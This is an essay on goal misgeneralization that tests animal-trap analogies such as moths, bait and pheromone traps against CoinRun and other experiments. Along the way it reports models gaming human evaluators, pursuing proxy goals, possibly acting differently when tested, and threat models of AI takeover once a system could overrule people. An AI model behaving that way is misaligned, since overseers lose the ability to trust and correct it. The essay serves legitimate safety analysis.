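# Where animal traps fail as analogies for goal misgeneralization in AI

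## What are animal traps, and what is goal misgeneralization?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended. During training the two goals led to the same behaviour, so nobody could tell them apart until the situation changed. Writers on AI often explain the idea with animals that are harmed in surroundings their ancestors never met, such as moths drawn to lamps, rats that eat poisoned bait, and male moths caught in glue traps that smell of females. Biologists call such cases evolutionary traps and have their own account of why they happen. Some people think these cases tell us something about what AI systems will do, while others think the comparison is misleading.

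### Three traps

Moths and other night-flying insects gather around flames and lamps, circle them and often crash. People have long used this behavior to trap them, and the earliest written records of light traps date from the Roman Empire, around 1 AD (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024, *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*). A popular explanation is that moths steer by the moon and mistake the lamp for it. Other theories are that they fly toward the light as they would toward a gap in the leaves, that the heat draws them, or that the glare blinds them. When Fabian and colleagues filmed the flights in three dimensions, they found that insects turn their backs to the light and do not steer directly toward it, so the familiar picture of attraction is at least partly wrong.

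Poisoned bait is food mixed with poison. A rat eats it because it smells and tastes like food, and for nearly all of rats' history, things that smelled and tasted like food were food. Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, mention poisonous baits and bug zappers as household tools that exploit animals' mistakes in perceiving and classifying things. The rat is a less clear example than a moth, because many animals are wary of new objects or foods (neophobia), and animals easily learn to connect a taste with the nausea that followed it.

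The glue trap is a piece of cardboard with glue and a female moth pheromone on it. A pheromone is a chemical signal between members of a species. Males fly to the scent, get stuck and die, and without mates the females produce no larvae. In *The smallest possible button*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Neil (2023) describes buying such a trap and being struck by how little it takes to exploit an old mating instinct. Neil suggests that a superintelligent system might find equally small "buttons" in people. That argument puts humans in the moth's place, whereas an analogy with goal misgeneralization puts the AI system there.

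Each case involves a cue, a feature that an animal or model responds to because it used to go with something that mattered. The smell of food went with nourishment, and the pheromone went with a female. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) describes how such a link can break when people suddenly alter an environment. An animal that keeps responding to the cue then survives or reproduces less well. This is called an evolutionary trap, or an ecological trap if the response is a choice of habitat. Schlaepfer and colleagues add that a trap can drive a population extinct if its numbers fall too far before it adapts.

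An animal trap can exist without anyone setting it. Greggor and colleagues describe an Australian beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, that is attracted to beer bottles because their colour and contours resemble those of a mate, and turtles and seabirds that swallow plastic resembling their prey. *Evolution of the polycrisis*, a paper on traps in human societies, includes artificial lights and insects among its key examples. Pest controllers do set traps on purpose, and Robertson et al. (2017) judge this an effective method that can target a particular species. Not every animal falls for something new, though passing up a good new food is also a mistake. According to *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2022), an animal can approach, avoid or ignore something novel, and its mistakes range from moderate to severe.

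### A capable system with the wrong goal

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, a large set of numbers, so that the network's outputs score better. The training procedure has no access to the intended goal, which is what the designers want the system to pursue. It works from a specification, which is the reward, labels or written rules the designers use to express that goal. In reinforcement learning, the specification is a reward, a number the system receives after it acts. Training makes the actions that brought high rewards more likely.

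Informal discussion of systems that learn a goal other than the one specified, including the comparison to evolution, goes back to at least 2016. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments. Early drafts used the term "objective robustness failure", and the current name came from Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. The paper defines goal misgeneralization as a case where an agent earns little reward after its surroundings change because it still acts capably but "appears to optimize a different reward". This different reward corresponds to what the field often calls a proxy goal, which matched the intended goal in training but can diverge from it later.

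Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, put the definition into symbols. Let $R$ be the intended reward and $R'$ the proxy. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and let $\pi^{R}$ and $\pi^{R'}$ be the policies that would earn the most of each reward. Then goal misgeneralization means

$$\text{in training: } \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \qquad \text{in the new environment: } \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R}$$

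The problem is hard to spot because, as long as both approximations hold, the agent's behaviour doesn't show which reward it will follow later.

"Acts capably" also needs a test, or any failure could pass for the pursuit of some odd goal. Langosco and colleagues compare how likely an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how likely it is if the agent is following a fixed rule with no goal. If the first probability is higher and the reward is low, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. They tried this on artificial paths in a small grid. A path that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route had a probability of 0.0674. The calculation quickly becomes intractable for large environments, so in practice researchers look at the behaviour and argue about which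 goal fits it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gave a broader definition that covers any learning system. In this definition, a model has a goal if its behaviour in a setting amounts to doing some task well, even if it contains no representation of the goal or anything like a desire. The model must also still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning. One of the paper's examples involves no reward. The researchers gave Gopher, a large language model, ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of exactly two unknowns before working out a sum. Gopher learned from these in context, meaning that it used information in its current input and its weights did not change. When it was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

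In a capability failure, by contrast, the system loses the ability to act effectively. Shah and colleagues show both capability failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and scored around zero. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully past every obstacle, collected one penalty after another, and scored far worse than an agent that moves at random. This is why people concerned with safety worry more about goal misgeneralization than about capability failure.

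In specification gaming, by contrast, the system exploits a flaw in the specification itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case of what it calls "goal misspecification", in which training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making more of the answers correct. Langosco and colleagues distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by how well the system scores. A system that games its specification scores well on it, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward used to train it.

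In real systems, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from a faulty specification. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculated that it had seen few harmful questions in training and had simply learned to be informative. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have favoured the harmful answer, in which case the specification was at fault. Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation was right.

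### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agent only for getting the coin, which earned 10 points, so the specification had no flaw to exploit. They trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the end of the level therefore earned the same reward as getting the coin.

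In the test levels, the coin was in a random reachable place. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters. When the coin was off the route to the right-hand end, the level was also a distinguishing case, one in which the proxy goal and the intended goal require different actions. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

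The share of coins collected can be misleading, because an agent that only runs right will bump into many of them. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. They thought the small gap could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues, using a different training algorithm, made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than one that could not see it would have. The coin may therefore have had a slight influence, but none of these agents behaved as if collecting it was their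 goal.

"Run right" is itself an interpretation, so Langosco and colleagues tested it against a rival, "go to the wall", by making the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the network also had a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to it. A single training run had produced different proxies in the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward.

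The most useful result is that varying the coin's position in training reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent did much better at going for it in the test, and a larger share helped more. Shah and colleagues got the same benefit by varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level, after which their agent coped with coins anywhere. These levels reward reaching the coin but not reaching the wall, so training can separate the two goals. The 100,000 different layouts could not do this because they varied everything except the coin's position. The experimenters knew which feature to vary because they had fixed it themselves. The designers of a general-purpose system would have to guess, which Shah and colleagues consider the core difficulty with the remedy. Another complication is evaluation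 awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave differently in a test that separates the two goals than it does elsewhere.

CoinRun shows that goal misgeneralization can happen, but it provides little evidence of how often, since the experimenters built the ambiguity in. Later work has moved toward predicting which goal an agent will end up with. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different training sequences. They found that the more salient features of the training goal largely determine what the agents pursue afterwards, and that goals from early training can persist through later training.

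### The usual comparison

Set beside CoinRun, a pheromone trap looks familiar. In both, a process that rewards results shapes a response in one kind of surroundings, and the response carries on in another kind where it no longer pays. This is how the parts usually line up:

| Animal side | In the pheromone trap | AI side | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Males that found females left offspring | Training | Reward for reaching the coin |
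| Ancestral environment | The scent came from females | Training data | Levels with the coin at the right-hand end |
| Cue | Female pheromone | Proxy goal | Get to the right-hand end |
| Lamp or bait | Glue trap with the pheromone on it | New situation | Levels with the coin elsewhere |
| Animal | Male moth | Model | Trained agent |

The third row is a loose fit because it pairs a cue, which is a feature of the world, with a proxy goal, which is something that behaviour is directed at. The pheromone should be paired with the right-hand side of the screen, and "fly to the source of the scent" with "get to the right-hand end". People who use the comparison seldom address this mismatch, and it does little harm with the pheromone trap.

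The table also has no row for the intended goal. Many writers supply one, usually using humans rather than moths as the example. Langosco and colleagues remark that evolution "optimizes for genetic fitness" while people care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay, uses the sex drive, which was a reliable proxy for reproduction until contraceptives came along. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, lays out the full argument. According to the argument, evolution's "goal" is for animals to copy their genes as much as possible, but humans do not want that. We develop AI systems in a similar way, so they will not share the goal we have for them. The essay partly agrees with the conclusion but considers the argument beyond repair.

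### Illustration and evidence

Whether a flaw in the comparison matters depends on how the comparison is used. An illustration makes an idea easy to grasp. A reader who has never heard of reinforcement learning can understand what has gone wrong for the moth on the glue, and then see the same pattern in CoinRun. An illustration can work even if its facts are wrong. Someone who believes that moths steer by the moon will understand the idea of a cue that stopped being reliable as well as someone who has read Fabian and colleagues.

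An observation is evidence for a claim about AI only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Male moths will fly into glue traps tomorrow whether or not the next large language model pursues a proxy goal, so by itself their behavior is not evidence that the model will. It begins to be evidence if the same mechanism produces the result in both moths and models. Drug trials in mice tell us something about people because the two species share much of the relevant physiology. A drug's failure in a computer game about mice would not.

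Philosophers make much the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogies to suggest ideas from using them to justify conclusions, but adds that the two roles are "not entirely separable". Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, distinguishes conceptual analogies from predictive ones. Gentner (2025) summarizes the philosopher Mary Hesse's view that a fruitful scientific analogy needs causal relations as well as corresponding parts that resemble each other. The table above lists corresponding parts but does not establish that the causes are alike.

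Animal traps and goal misgeneralization may share at least one mechanism. Shah and colleagues point out that misgeneralization becomes possible whenever two settings of a network's weights do equally well on the training data but differ elsewhere, because the training score cannot separate them. Natural selection likewise cannot separate responses that lead to equal reproductive success. Before anyone made glue traps, a male moth that flew to the scent and one that somehow flew only to real females would have left about as many offspring. If this is the mechanism, the moth supports the modest claim that a process that selects on results can leave behind a response that fails in new surroundings. It does not show which of two equally good responses a neural network will learn. That depends on which is easier for the network and its training algorithm to learn, and a moth's genes and nervous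 system are poor guides to that. The moth also adds very little evidence that goal misgeneralization is possible in an AI system, since CoinRun shows this directly.

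## Does it matter that evolution intended nothing?

The people who trained the CoinRun agent wanted it to get the coin, so it failed when it ran past. Evolution intended nothing for the male moth stuck on the glue. Critics of evolutionary analogies often treat this as the most basic difference between the two cases. This difference makes it hard to say what the moth got wrong, but it changes less about how training produces a wrong goal.

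### Three layers in AI development

AI development involves a learned goal as well as an intended goal and a specification. The learned goal is the one that the trained system's behaviour serves. Any two of the three can differ. The table below shows this for CoinRun by varying both the reward and what the agent learns. In every row, the designers want the agent to get the coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end in training.

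| What earns the reward | What the agent learns to do | What happens when the coin moves |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the coin | Get the coin | The agent does what the designers want |
| Getting the coin | Run to the right-hand end | The agent misses the coin and scores badly (goal misgeneralization) |
| Reaching the right-hand end | Run to the right-hand end | The agent misses the coin and scores well (faulty specification) |
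| Reaching the right-hand end | Get the coin | The agent does what the designers want and scores badly |

The second row is Langosco and colleagues' experiment. The last row is hypothetical and a bit odd, but possible. A reward for reaching the end could have produced an agent that goes for coins, and the two mistakes would then have cancelled each other out.

Nature has no equivalent of the designers or of the left-hand column. Some variants of an animal leave more descendants than others, and later generations inherit their traits. Reproductive success resembles a reward in that it determines which variants spread. But specification gaming has no counterpart in natural selection, because it depends on a reward that badly expresses somebody's goal, and reproductive success isn't an attempt to express anything.

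Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, borrows an example from a biology textbook. Some bushes in a population evolve trunks, shade their neighbours and take their water and nutrients. Trees gradually replace the bushes. Once only trees are left, they shade each other, use much of their energy to grow trunks, and produce less fruit than the bushes did. If an orchard owner had let the plants compete for space in the hope of getting fruit, this would be a good example of specification gaming. In the wild, there is no owner whose intention the trees could fail to meet, so the same change isn't specification gaming.

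Goal misgeneralization also requires an intended goal, so anyone looking for it in animals has to choose a substitute for that goal. The substitute is usually the effect for which selection favoured the trait.

### What is a frog's detector for?

According to the selected-effect account of function, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander did much to develop, a trait's function is the effect that led selection to favour it in the animal's ancestors. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals with working hearts left more offspring because of the pumping, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product.

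This account is attractive because it gives us a standard that nobody had to set. A heart that can't pump is defective even though nobody designed it to pump. Likewise, we can say that the male moth's response to pheromone has the function of bringing him to a female, and that it doesn't do this in a glue trap.

Selection often fits several functions equally well. The standard example is the frog. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some fibres in a frog's optic nerve fire when a small dark object moves across its view. Frogs snap at such objects, which in a pond are mostly insects, but they will also snap at a lead pellet. Whether a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake depends on what its detector represents. If the detector represents flies or food, the pellet is a mistake, but if it represents food, a poisonous fly is a mistake too. If it represents small dark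 moving things, the frog made no mistake, though it got no food.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that evolutionary history cannot settle which of these answers is right. In the ponds where frogs evolved, snapping at flies was also snapping at small dark moving things, so a frog left the same number of offspring under either description. CoinRun's training levels had the same ambiguity.

One response is to ask which property caused something to be selected. Elliott Sober, another philosopher, illustrated this with a toy that sorts balls by dropping them through smaller and smaller holes. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they were selected for their size. The same reasoning rules out some descriptions of what frogs evolved to catch. If buzzing made no difference to whether a frog caught or digested an insect, frogs did not evolve to catch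 things that buzz.

This doesn't settle the main question, because two properties of the fly had effects at different steps. Being small, dark and moving made the detector fire, and being nutritious helped the frog leave offspring. Millikan bases her answer on what the rest of the frog needs from the detector, which is food, while Neander bases hers on what the detector itself responds to, which is small, dark, moving things. Philosophers still disagree about which is right.

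The moth's response has a similar series of steps. Pheromone reaches the male's antennae, he flies to its source, the source is a female, they mate, and she lays eggs. The moth in the glue trap succeeded if we describe the response as "fly to the source of the scent" and failed if we describe it as "find a mate". People can agree about everything that happened to the moth and still disagree about his true goal, so their disagreement is partly about how to describe him. But the evidence does exclude some answers. Males did not evolve to find cardboard, and experiments can show which molecules they respond to.

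Biologists mostly don't need to resolve this. Under Schlaepfer and colleagues' definition, a trap depends on whether the animal now survives or reproduces less well, which we can measure without deciding what the animal was trying to do. In CoinRun, people can argue about what the agent learned, and Langosco and colleagues had to test whether it was heading for the wall. But the intended goal was never in doubt, because they could say they wanted the agent to get the coin.

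### Is fitness the target or the measurement?

In the usual argument from evolution, which uses contraception as its example, the target is the last step in the series, inclusive genetic fitness. This measures how well a gene spreads, both through its carriers' own offspring and through the help they give to others who carry it.

Sotala thinks this confuses a measurement with a target, and gives an example in which someone breeds moths to be pale. Suppose that one gene sets the colour, with a light variant $B_1$ and a dark variant $B_2$, and that each moth has two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. That makes 120 copies of $B_1$ and 80 of $B_2$. The breeder keeps every moth in the light group, 36 of the mixed group and 8 of the dark group, because some of these look pale enough. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the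 gene, then

$$\text{fitness of } B_1 = \frac{3600 + 1800}{120} = 45 \qquad \text{fitness of } B_2 = \frac{1800 + 800}{80} = 32.5$$

The light variant's share of the population rises from 60% to 67.5%. It has the higher fitness, but the breeder was selecting for light moths, and the two fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness. It would be strange to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness in both cases.

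The arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting. Peppered moths in England were mostly pale until soot blackened some cities. Dark moths were then harder for birds to see there, and they became common. When the air cleared, pale moths took over again. Sotala concludes that evolution selects for particular traits, which change with the environment, and that fitness measures how strongly it selects for them at a given time. By contrast, developers who train a system to classify pictures keep the same criterion throughout training.

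Sotala then argues that humans have mostly kept the desires that selection gave them, including separate desires to have sex, to have children and to look after children. Foragers limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide, and in a 2022 survey only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them. On this view, the human case is weak evidence that an AI system would keep caring about whatever its training had selected for.

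One reader objected that traits such as colour are not arbitrary targets in the wild. Dark moths spread because they survived better against soot, whereas the breeder chooses a colour first and fitness follows from that choice. Survival and reproduction are therefore better candidates than any colour for what selection favours in the wild. The reader added that criteria often change in AI too. When a program learns Go by playing copies of itself, a tactic may help it early on and hurt it later, once its opponents have learned to defend against it. Sotala answered that such a program is always rewarded for winning, whereas evolution can reverse itself completely. For example, bacteria can benefit from making a toxin until all their surviving competitors are immune, and then benefit from stopping.

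I̶n the same exchange, Sotala separated two versions of the argument from evolution.

Sotala accepts the weak version of the evolution analogy, which is that a drive keeps operating when circumstances change, regardless of what it used to achieve, so a goal trained in one context may not produce the intended results in another. Sotala rejects the strong version, which is that human history gives us good reason to expect an AI system's behaviour to end up unrecognizably far from what its developers intended. Goal misgeneralization requires only the weak version, which, as far as I can tell, doesn't depend on fitness having been a target.

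The strong version also needs an agreed standard of failure, and there isn't one. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* reports Jacob Cannell's view that humans are a great success for evolution, because there are over 10,000 times as many copies of our genes as a typical great ape species would have, but argues that humans are obviously a failure of alignment. More population data wouldn't settle this, because nobody set the goal in dispute.

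### MacAskill's objections and the replies

The argument reached a wider audience through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes one of the book's examples, the taste for sugar. Early humans who liked sweet things found more energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems internal drives that are just as hard to foresee, and that diverge from human well-being once the systems have more control over their surroundings.

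The philosopher Will MacAskill objected in a review on X that evolution "wasn't trying, in any meaningful sense" to produce creatures that would maximize their fitness in new environments. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to build systems that pursue their intended goals in new situations. They can watch a system in a very wide range of situations, including ones chosen to make it fail. They can shape a single mind in fine detail during training, whereas evolution selected among randomly varying genomes. Interpretability tools give them a partial view of what happens inside the system. They can also train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly favored.

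Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, replied that these points miss the analogy's purpose. In Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution, along with examples from AI, to show that the link between a training environment and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood, even within a single training run. Its pessimistic conclusion depends on the further premises that some of the odd preferences are hard to spot and fix, and that some appear only after the system has reflected at length, changed itself or built other AI systems. MacAskill's list describes the whole process of developing an AI system, in which people look at results and make changes, so it doesn't show that a single run is predictable. Gillen accepted that the list could count against the further premises, but thought the strange behaviour of existing language models showed how poorly current detection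 and repair methods work.

Readers objected to this. One asked which of MacAskill's points could not apply to a single training run, and Gillen explained that the term meant running the training algorithm on a set of data with no human inspecting and adjusting along the way. The reader replied that very few people would read the book that way and that the book was not so precise. If its argument was that narrow, the reader said, Yudkowsky and Soares needed to explain how it applies to the way developers train models, with repeated inspection and correction. Gillen agreed that they hadn't explained this, but thought the omission unimportant in a book for the general public.

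Gillen seems right about what the analogy can support, but this makes evolution less useful to the pessimists. Their argument depends mostly on premises about spotting and fixing bad preferences, and evolution provides no evidence for those premises. Evolution involved no attempts to find or correct misdirected drives, so evidence that correction fails has to come from cases where somebody tried it.

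In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but expects them to fall short if companies race to build superintelligence. He complains that developers' fixes tend to be shallow. For instance, researchers work hard to keep a model within limits, but those limits fail when users switch to Portuguese. MacAskill answered that none of this shows that an AI takeover is overwhelmingly likely, and suggested a risk between 1% and 40%. By this point the two were arguing about how well the tools work and were no longer discussing evolution.

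### A designer who leaves

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that human evolution is not a great analogy for building advanced AI. He also offers a thought experiment that adds an intelligent designer, Ev, to the human story and keeps the rest the same. About 100,000 years ago, Ev sets out to build humans with high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives to steer it. Injuries hurt, so people learn to avoid them. Sugar on the tongue is rewarding, especially when they are hungry. Ev tests her humans on the African savannah, adjusts the design, and then leaves them alone.

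When Ev comes back, people care about many things she could not have predicted in detail. They avoid walking under ladders and follow the position of Jupiter. They eat ice cream, and satisfy an urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them. Every drive was a sensible choice for the savannah, and Ev had a clear goal throughout.

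Ev's story has all three layers. Her intended goal is fitness, her specification is the set of innate drives, and the learned goals are whatever adults end up caring about. Specification gaming therefore has a place in it. A person who drinks something sweetened with sucralose sets off Ev's reward for sugar without eating any. The training in this story is what a person learns over a lifetime, which Quintin Pope also considers a better comparison than evolution in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*

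The thought experiment suggests that having an intention is not enough to prevent the problem. It is weaker evidence that a real designer would fail, because Byrnes has Ev give people the drives that humans actually have, and history then goes as it actually did. A more careful Ev might have asked what people would do with a sugar refinery. She also does nothing for 100,000 years. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* treats this absence as the important part and calls it "slack", the room a learning process has before anything corrects it. An Ev who visited every decade could have noticed sweeteners early and changed the drive. Byrnes makes her leave because people may eventually let AI systems act and invent things on their own, without approving the details. How well the story fits AI therefore depends on how closely developers keep supervising their systems.

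### Is breeding a better comparison?

A breeder has a goal and keeps pursuing it. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape the result. He suggests animal breeding as a better one. If someone bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have those traits across the range of things that humans do now. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully and without a break, it might not fail until the people it produced were far more capable than anyone today.

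*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that breeders choose the environments their animals live in, much as developers choose the text that a language model learns from. Langosco and colleagues used this kind of control when they moved the coin in some training levels. Natural selection involves no such control, so nothing arranged for male moths to encounter glue traps in advance.

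A member of MIRI's staff, giving a personal view, objected that selection shapes only the traits it acts on. Tigers are bright orange because the deer they hunt can't easily tell orange from green, so selection didn't push their fur toward a colour that would also hide them from us. Developers may have similar blind spots, and a system could develop in any direction that their tests don't cover. Dog breeding has produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe, and the staff member thought the problem worse for AI, because dog breeders at least start from an animal whose basic traits are well known.

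The pug is an odd example of a blind spot, since anyone can hear it wheeze. Breeders kept selecting for flat faces anyway, so its breathing trouble looks more like the result of a faulty specification than of a hidden goal. The tiger fits the objection better, although nobody bred tigers, and their orange fur didn't make them easier for deer to see.

Another critic pointed out that systems that would pass the same tests are not all equally likely to emerge from training. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions that fit their data, and developers can supply billions of examples of what they want. Training has produced language models that write fluent English, while nobody could breed a dog to speak it. The critic thought the real difficulty was knowing which data would lead to the behaviour we want. The staff member agreed that the preference for simple functions gives some grounds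 for hope, but did not think it was strong enough to remove the problem. CoinRun partly supports both views, because the agent learned a simple but wrong rule, "run right", until the researchers changed the data.

Another objection is that breeding leaves out the last step of the evolutionary story, in which humans went from having few options to having a great many. An AI system might go through a similar change if it became able to act without human control, and that is hard to test for beforehand. Bensinger compares this to a ruler who gives a general one new soldier a day. Even if the army grows slowly, the general's behavior while too weak to stage a coup doesn't reliably show what the general will do once a coup could succeed. Breeders rarely face this problem because their animals don't become powerful enough to overrule them. The objection seriously limits Christiano's comparison,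 though it concerns systems far more capable than any in CoinRun.

### How an intention gets into training

The pheromone trap and CoinRun differ in how the failure can be corrected. Langosco and colleagues could check the agent against a standard and change the training levels. A population of moths can also come to resist a trap, but only if some moths already differ in a way that helps them avoid it, and those moths survive to breed.

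However, the researchers' intention affected what the network learned only once they added training cases that distinguished the two goals. They already wanted the agent to reach the coin during the original training, but it learned to run right. If developers don't think of a case that would separate two goals, or can't construct one, training can't distinguish those goals any more than selection could with the moth.

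## Is a moth at a lamp pursuing a wrong goal at all?

The male moth in the glue trap did reach the source of the scent, so it makes sense to describe him as a capable animal with a misdirected goal. The moth at a lamp is a more famous but worse example, because Fabian and colleagues' films suggest that a lamp upsets a moth's sense of which way is up. If so, the moth has lost the ability to stay upright, whatever its goals are.

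### Why a lamp upsets an insect's flight

People can feel which way is down because the inner ear senses gravity. Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Lured to Lights in the Night* explains that insects can't do this in flight, because their sense organs are too small and they accelerate too fast. Most of the other senses that steady a flying insect measure how fast it is rotating, not which way up it is. The sky is normally brighter than the ground, even at night, so most flying insects turn their backs toward the brightest part of what they see. This reflex, called the dorsal light response, keeps an insect upright under an open sky.

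Near a lamp, the brightest thing may be beside, behind or below the insect. The reflex still works as usual, but now it tips the insect over. This changes where the insect goes, because its wings push in a nearly fixed direction relative to its body and it has to tilt to turn, much as an aeroplane banks. As a simplification, suppose that the wings push with a force $L$ straight out through the insect's back, and that the insect tilts sideways by an angle $\varphi$. Then

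$$\text{force holding it up} = L\cos\varphi \qquad \text{force pulling it sideways} = L\sin\varphi$$

Yellow underwing moths tilted by a median of 48° near a lamp, compared with about 14° under diffuse light from above. At 48°, the upward component of the force from the wings is about two-thirds of the total, and the component toward the lamp is about three-quarters.

What happens next depends on where the lamp is:

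- **Beside the insect:** The sideways pull bends its path toward the lamp. The lamp is still beside it after it has turned a little, so it keeps tilting and turning, and ends up in orbit.
- **Behind the insect:** Turning its back toward the lamp raises its head. It climbs steeply, loses speed and stalls.
- **Below the insect:** It flips upside down, so its wings push it toward the ground and it dives. It often rights itself once it is below the lamp, then climbs and flips again.

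### What the cameras recorded

Fabian and colleagues made 477 field recordings of wild insects in Costa Rica, using infrared light that the insects probably could not see. The recordings covered ten orders, but most were of moths and butterflies. Among 387 recordings of moths and butterflies, 222 showed flipping, 172 showed stalling and 158 showed orbiting, so the familiar circling was the least common of the three. In 41 recordings without a lamp, the researchers saw three stalls and no orbiting or flipping.

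To measure the tilt, they glued small reflective markers to moths and dragonflies and tracked them in a tent two metres across. They scored the tilt from 1, when the insect's back points directly at the light, to −1, when it points directly away. Near a lamp, the score was between 0.79 and 0.84 for all four kinds of insect in the main analysis. In darkness, it was 0.17 for common darter dragonflies, the only species they reported in the dark.

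A further experiment showed that the direction of the light matters more than its presence. The researchers shone an ultraviolet lamp down onto a white sheet on the ground, and insects flipped over in 42 of 46 recordings. They then lit a sheet stretched overhead, which gave a diffuse glow like the sky's, and no insect orbited, stalled or flipped in 85% of 55 recordings. Insects also flew much straighter under the overhead sheet than near a lamp. The median ratio of path length to straight-line distance was 1.21 under the sheet and 3.21 near a lamp.

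These results count against the older explanations of why insects gather at lamps:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What Fabian and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Insects head for light as they would for a gap in the leaves | Flight straight toward the lamp | Flight mostly at right angles to the lamp's direction |
| Insects steer by the moon and mistake the lamp for it | An insect keeps the lamp on the same side of its body | When the researchers switched from one lamp to another, 25 of the 37 insects that orbited the new lamp did so in the opposite direction |
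| Heat attracts insects | LED lamps, which give off very little infrared, trap few insects | LED lamps trap vast numbers |
| Glare blinds insects | Flight with no clear pattern | Three predictable patterns |

The researchers also simulated an insect that tilts its back toward the light, and it orbited, stalled or flipped depending on where it started. Across 300 runs with random settings, most of the simulated insects stayed near the lamp. With the tilting turned off, they moved away from the lamp at a median of 1.85 metres per second.

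Not every insect behaves like this. In 71 flights in the tent, three oleander hawkmoths flew over the lamps without flipping or orbiting. Their index was 0.24, barely higher than the dragonflies' in darkness. Wild fruit flies also flew normally. It isn't clear why, especially since people often catch oleander hawkmoths in light traps outdoors. Fabian told Scientific American, in *Why Insects Are Attracted to Light at Night*, that some species may be able to suppress or increase the response depending on the circumstances.

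Other studies found insects flying straight at lamps. In *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* (2025), a third of the male moths flew directly toward the lamp, compared with only 0.6% of the females that weren't laying eggs. Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024), in *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, exposed 428 wild moths to pulses of light like those from passing headlights. Pulses from one type of cool white LED made both erratic flight and flight toward the light more common. The dorsal light response therefore best explains what most insects do close to a lamp, but it probably doesn't explain everything insects do around lights.

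Fabian and colleagues did not test whether lamps attract insects from far away. They know of only one experiment that tracked moths released far from a lamp. Of 50 moths released 85 metres away, two ended their flight at the lamp. This suggests that a lamp mostly traps insects that happen to pass close by.

### Lost control or a misplaced goal?

The moon story made the lamp look like a good example of goal misgeneralization. The moon is so far away that its direction barely changes as a moth flies, so a moth that keeps it at a constant angle flies in a straight line. A moth that keeps a nearby lamp at a constant angle in front of it spirals into the lamp. In this story, the moth still navigates as well as before but uses the wrong light.

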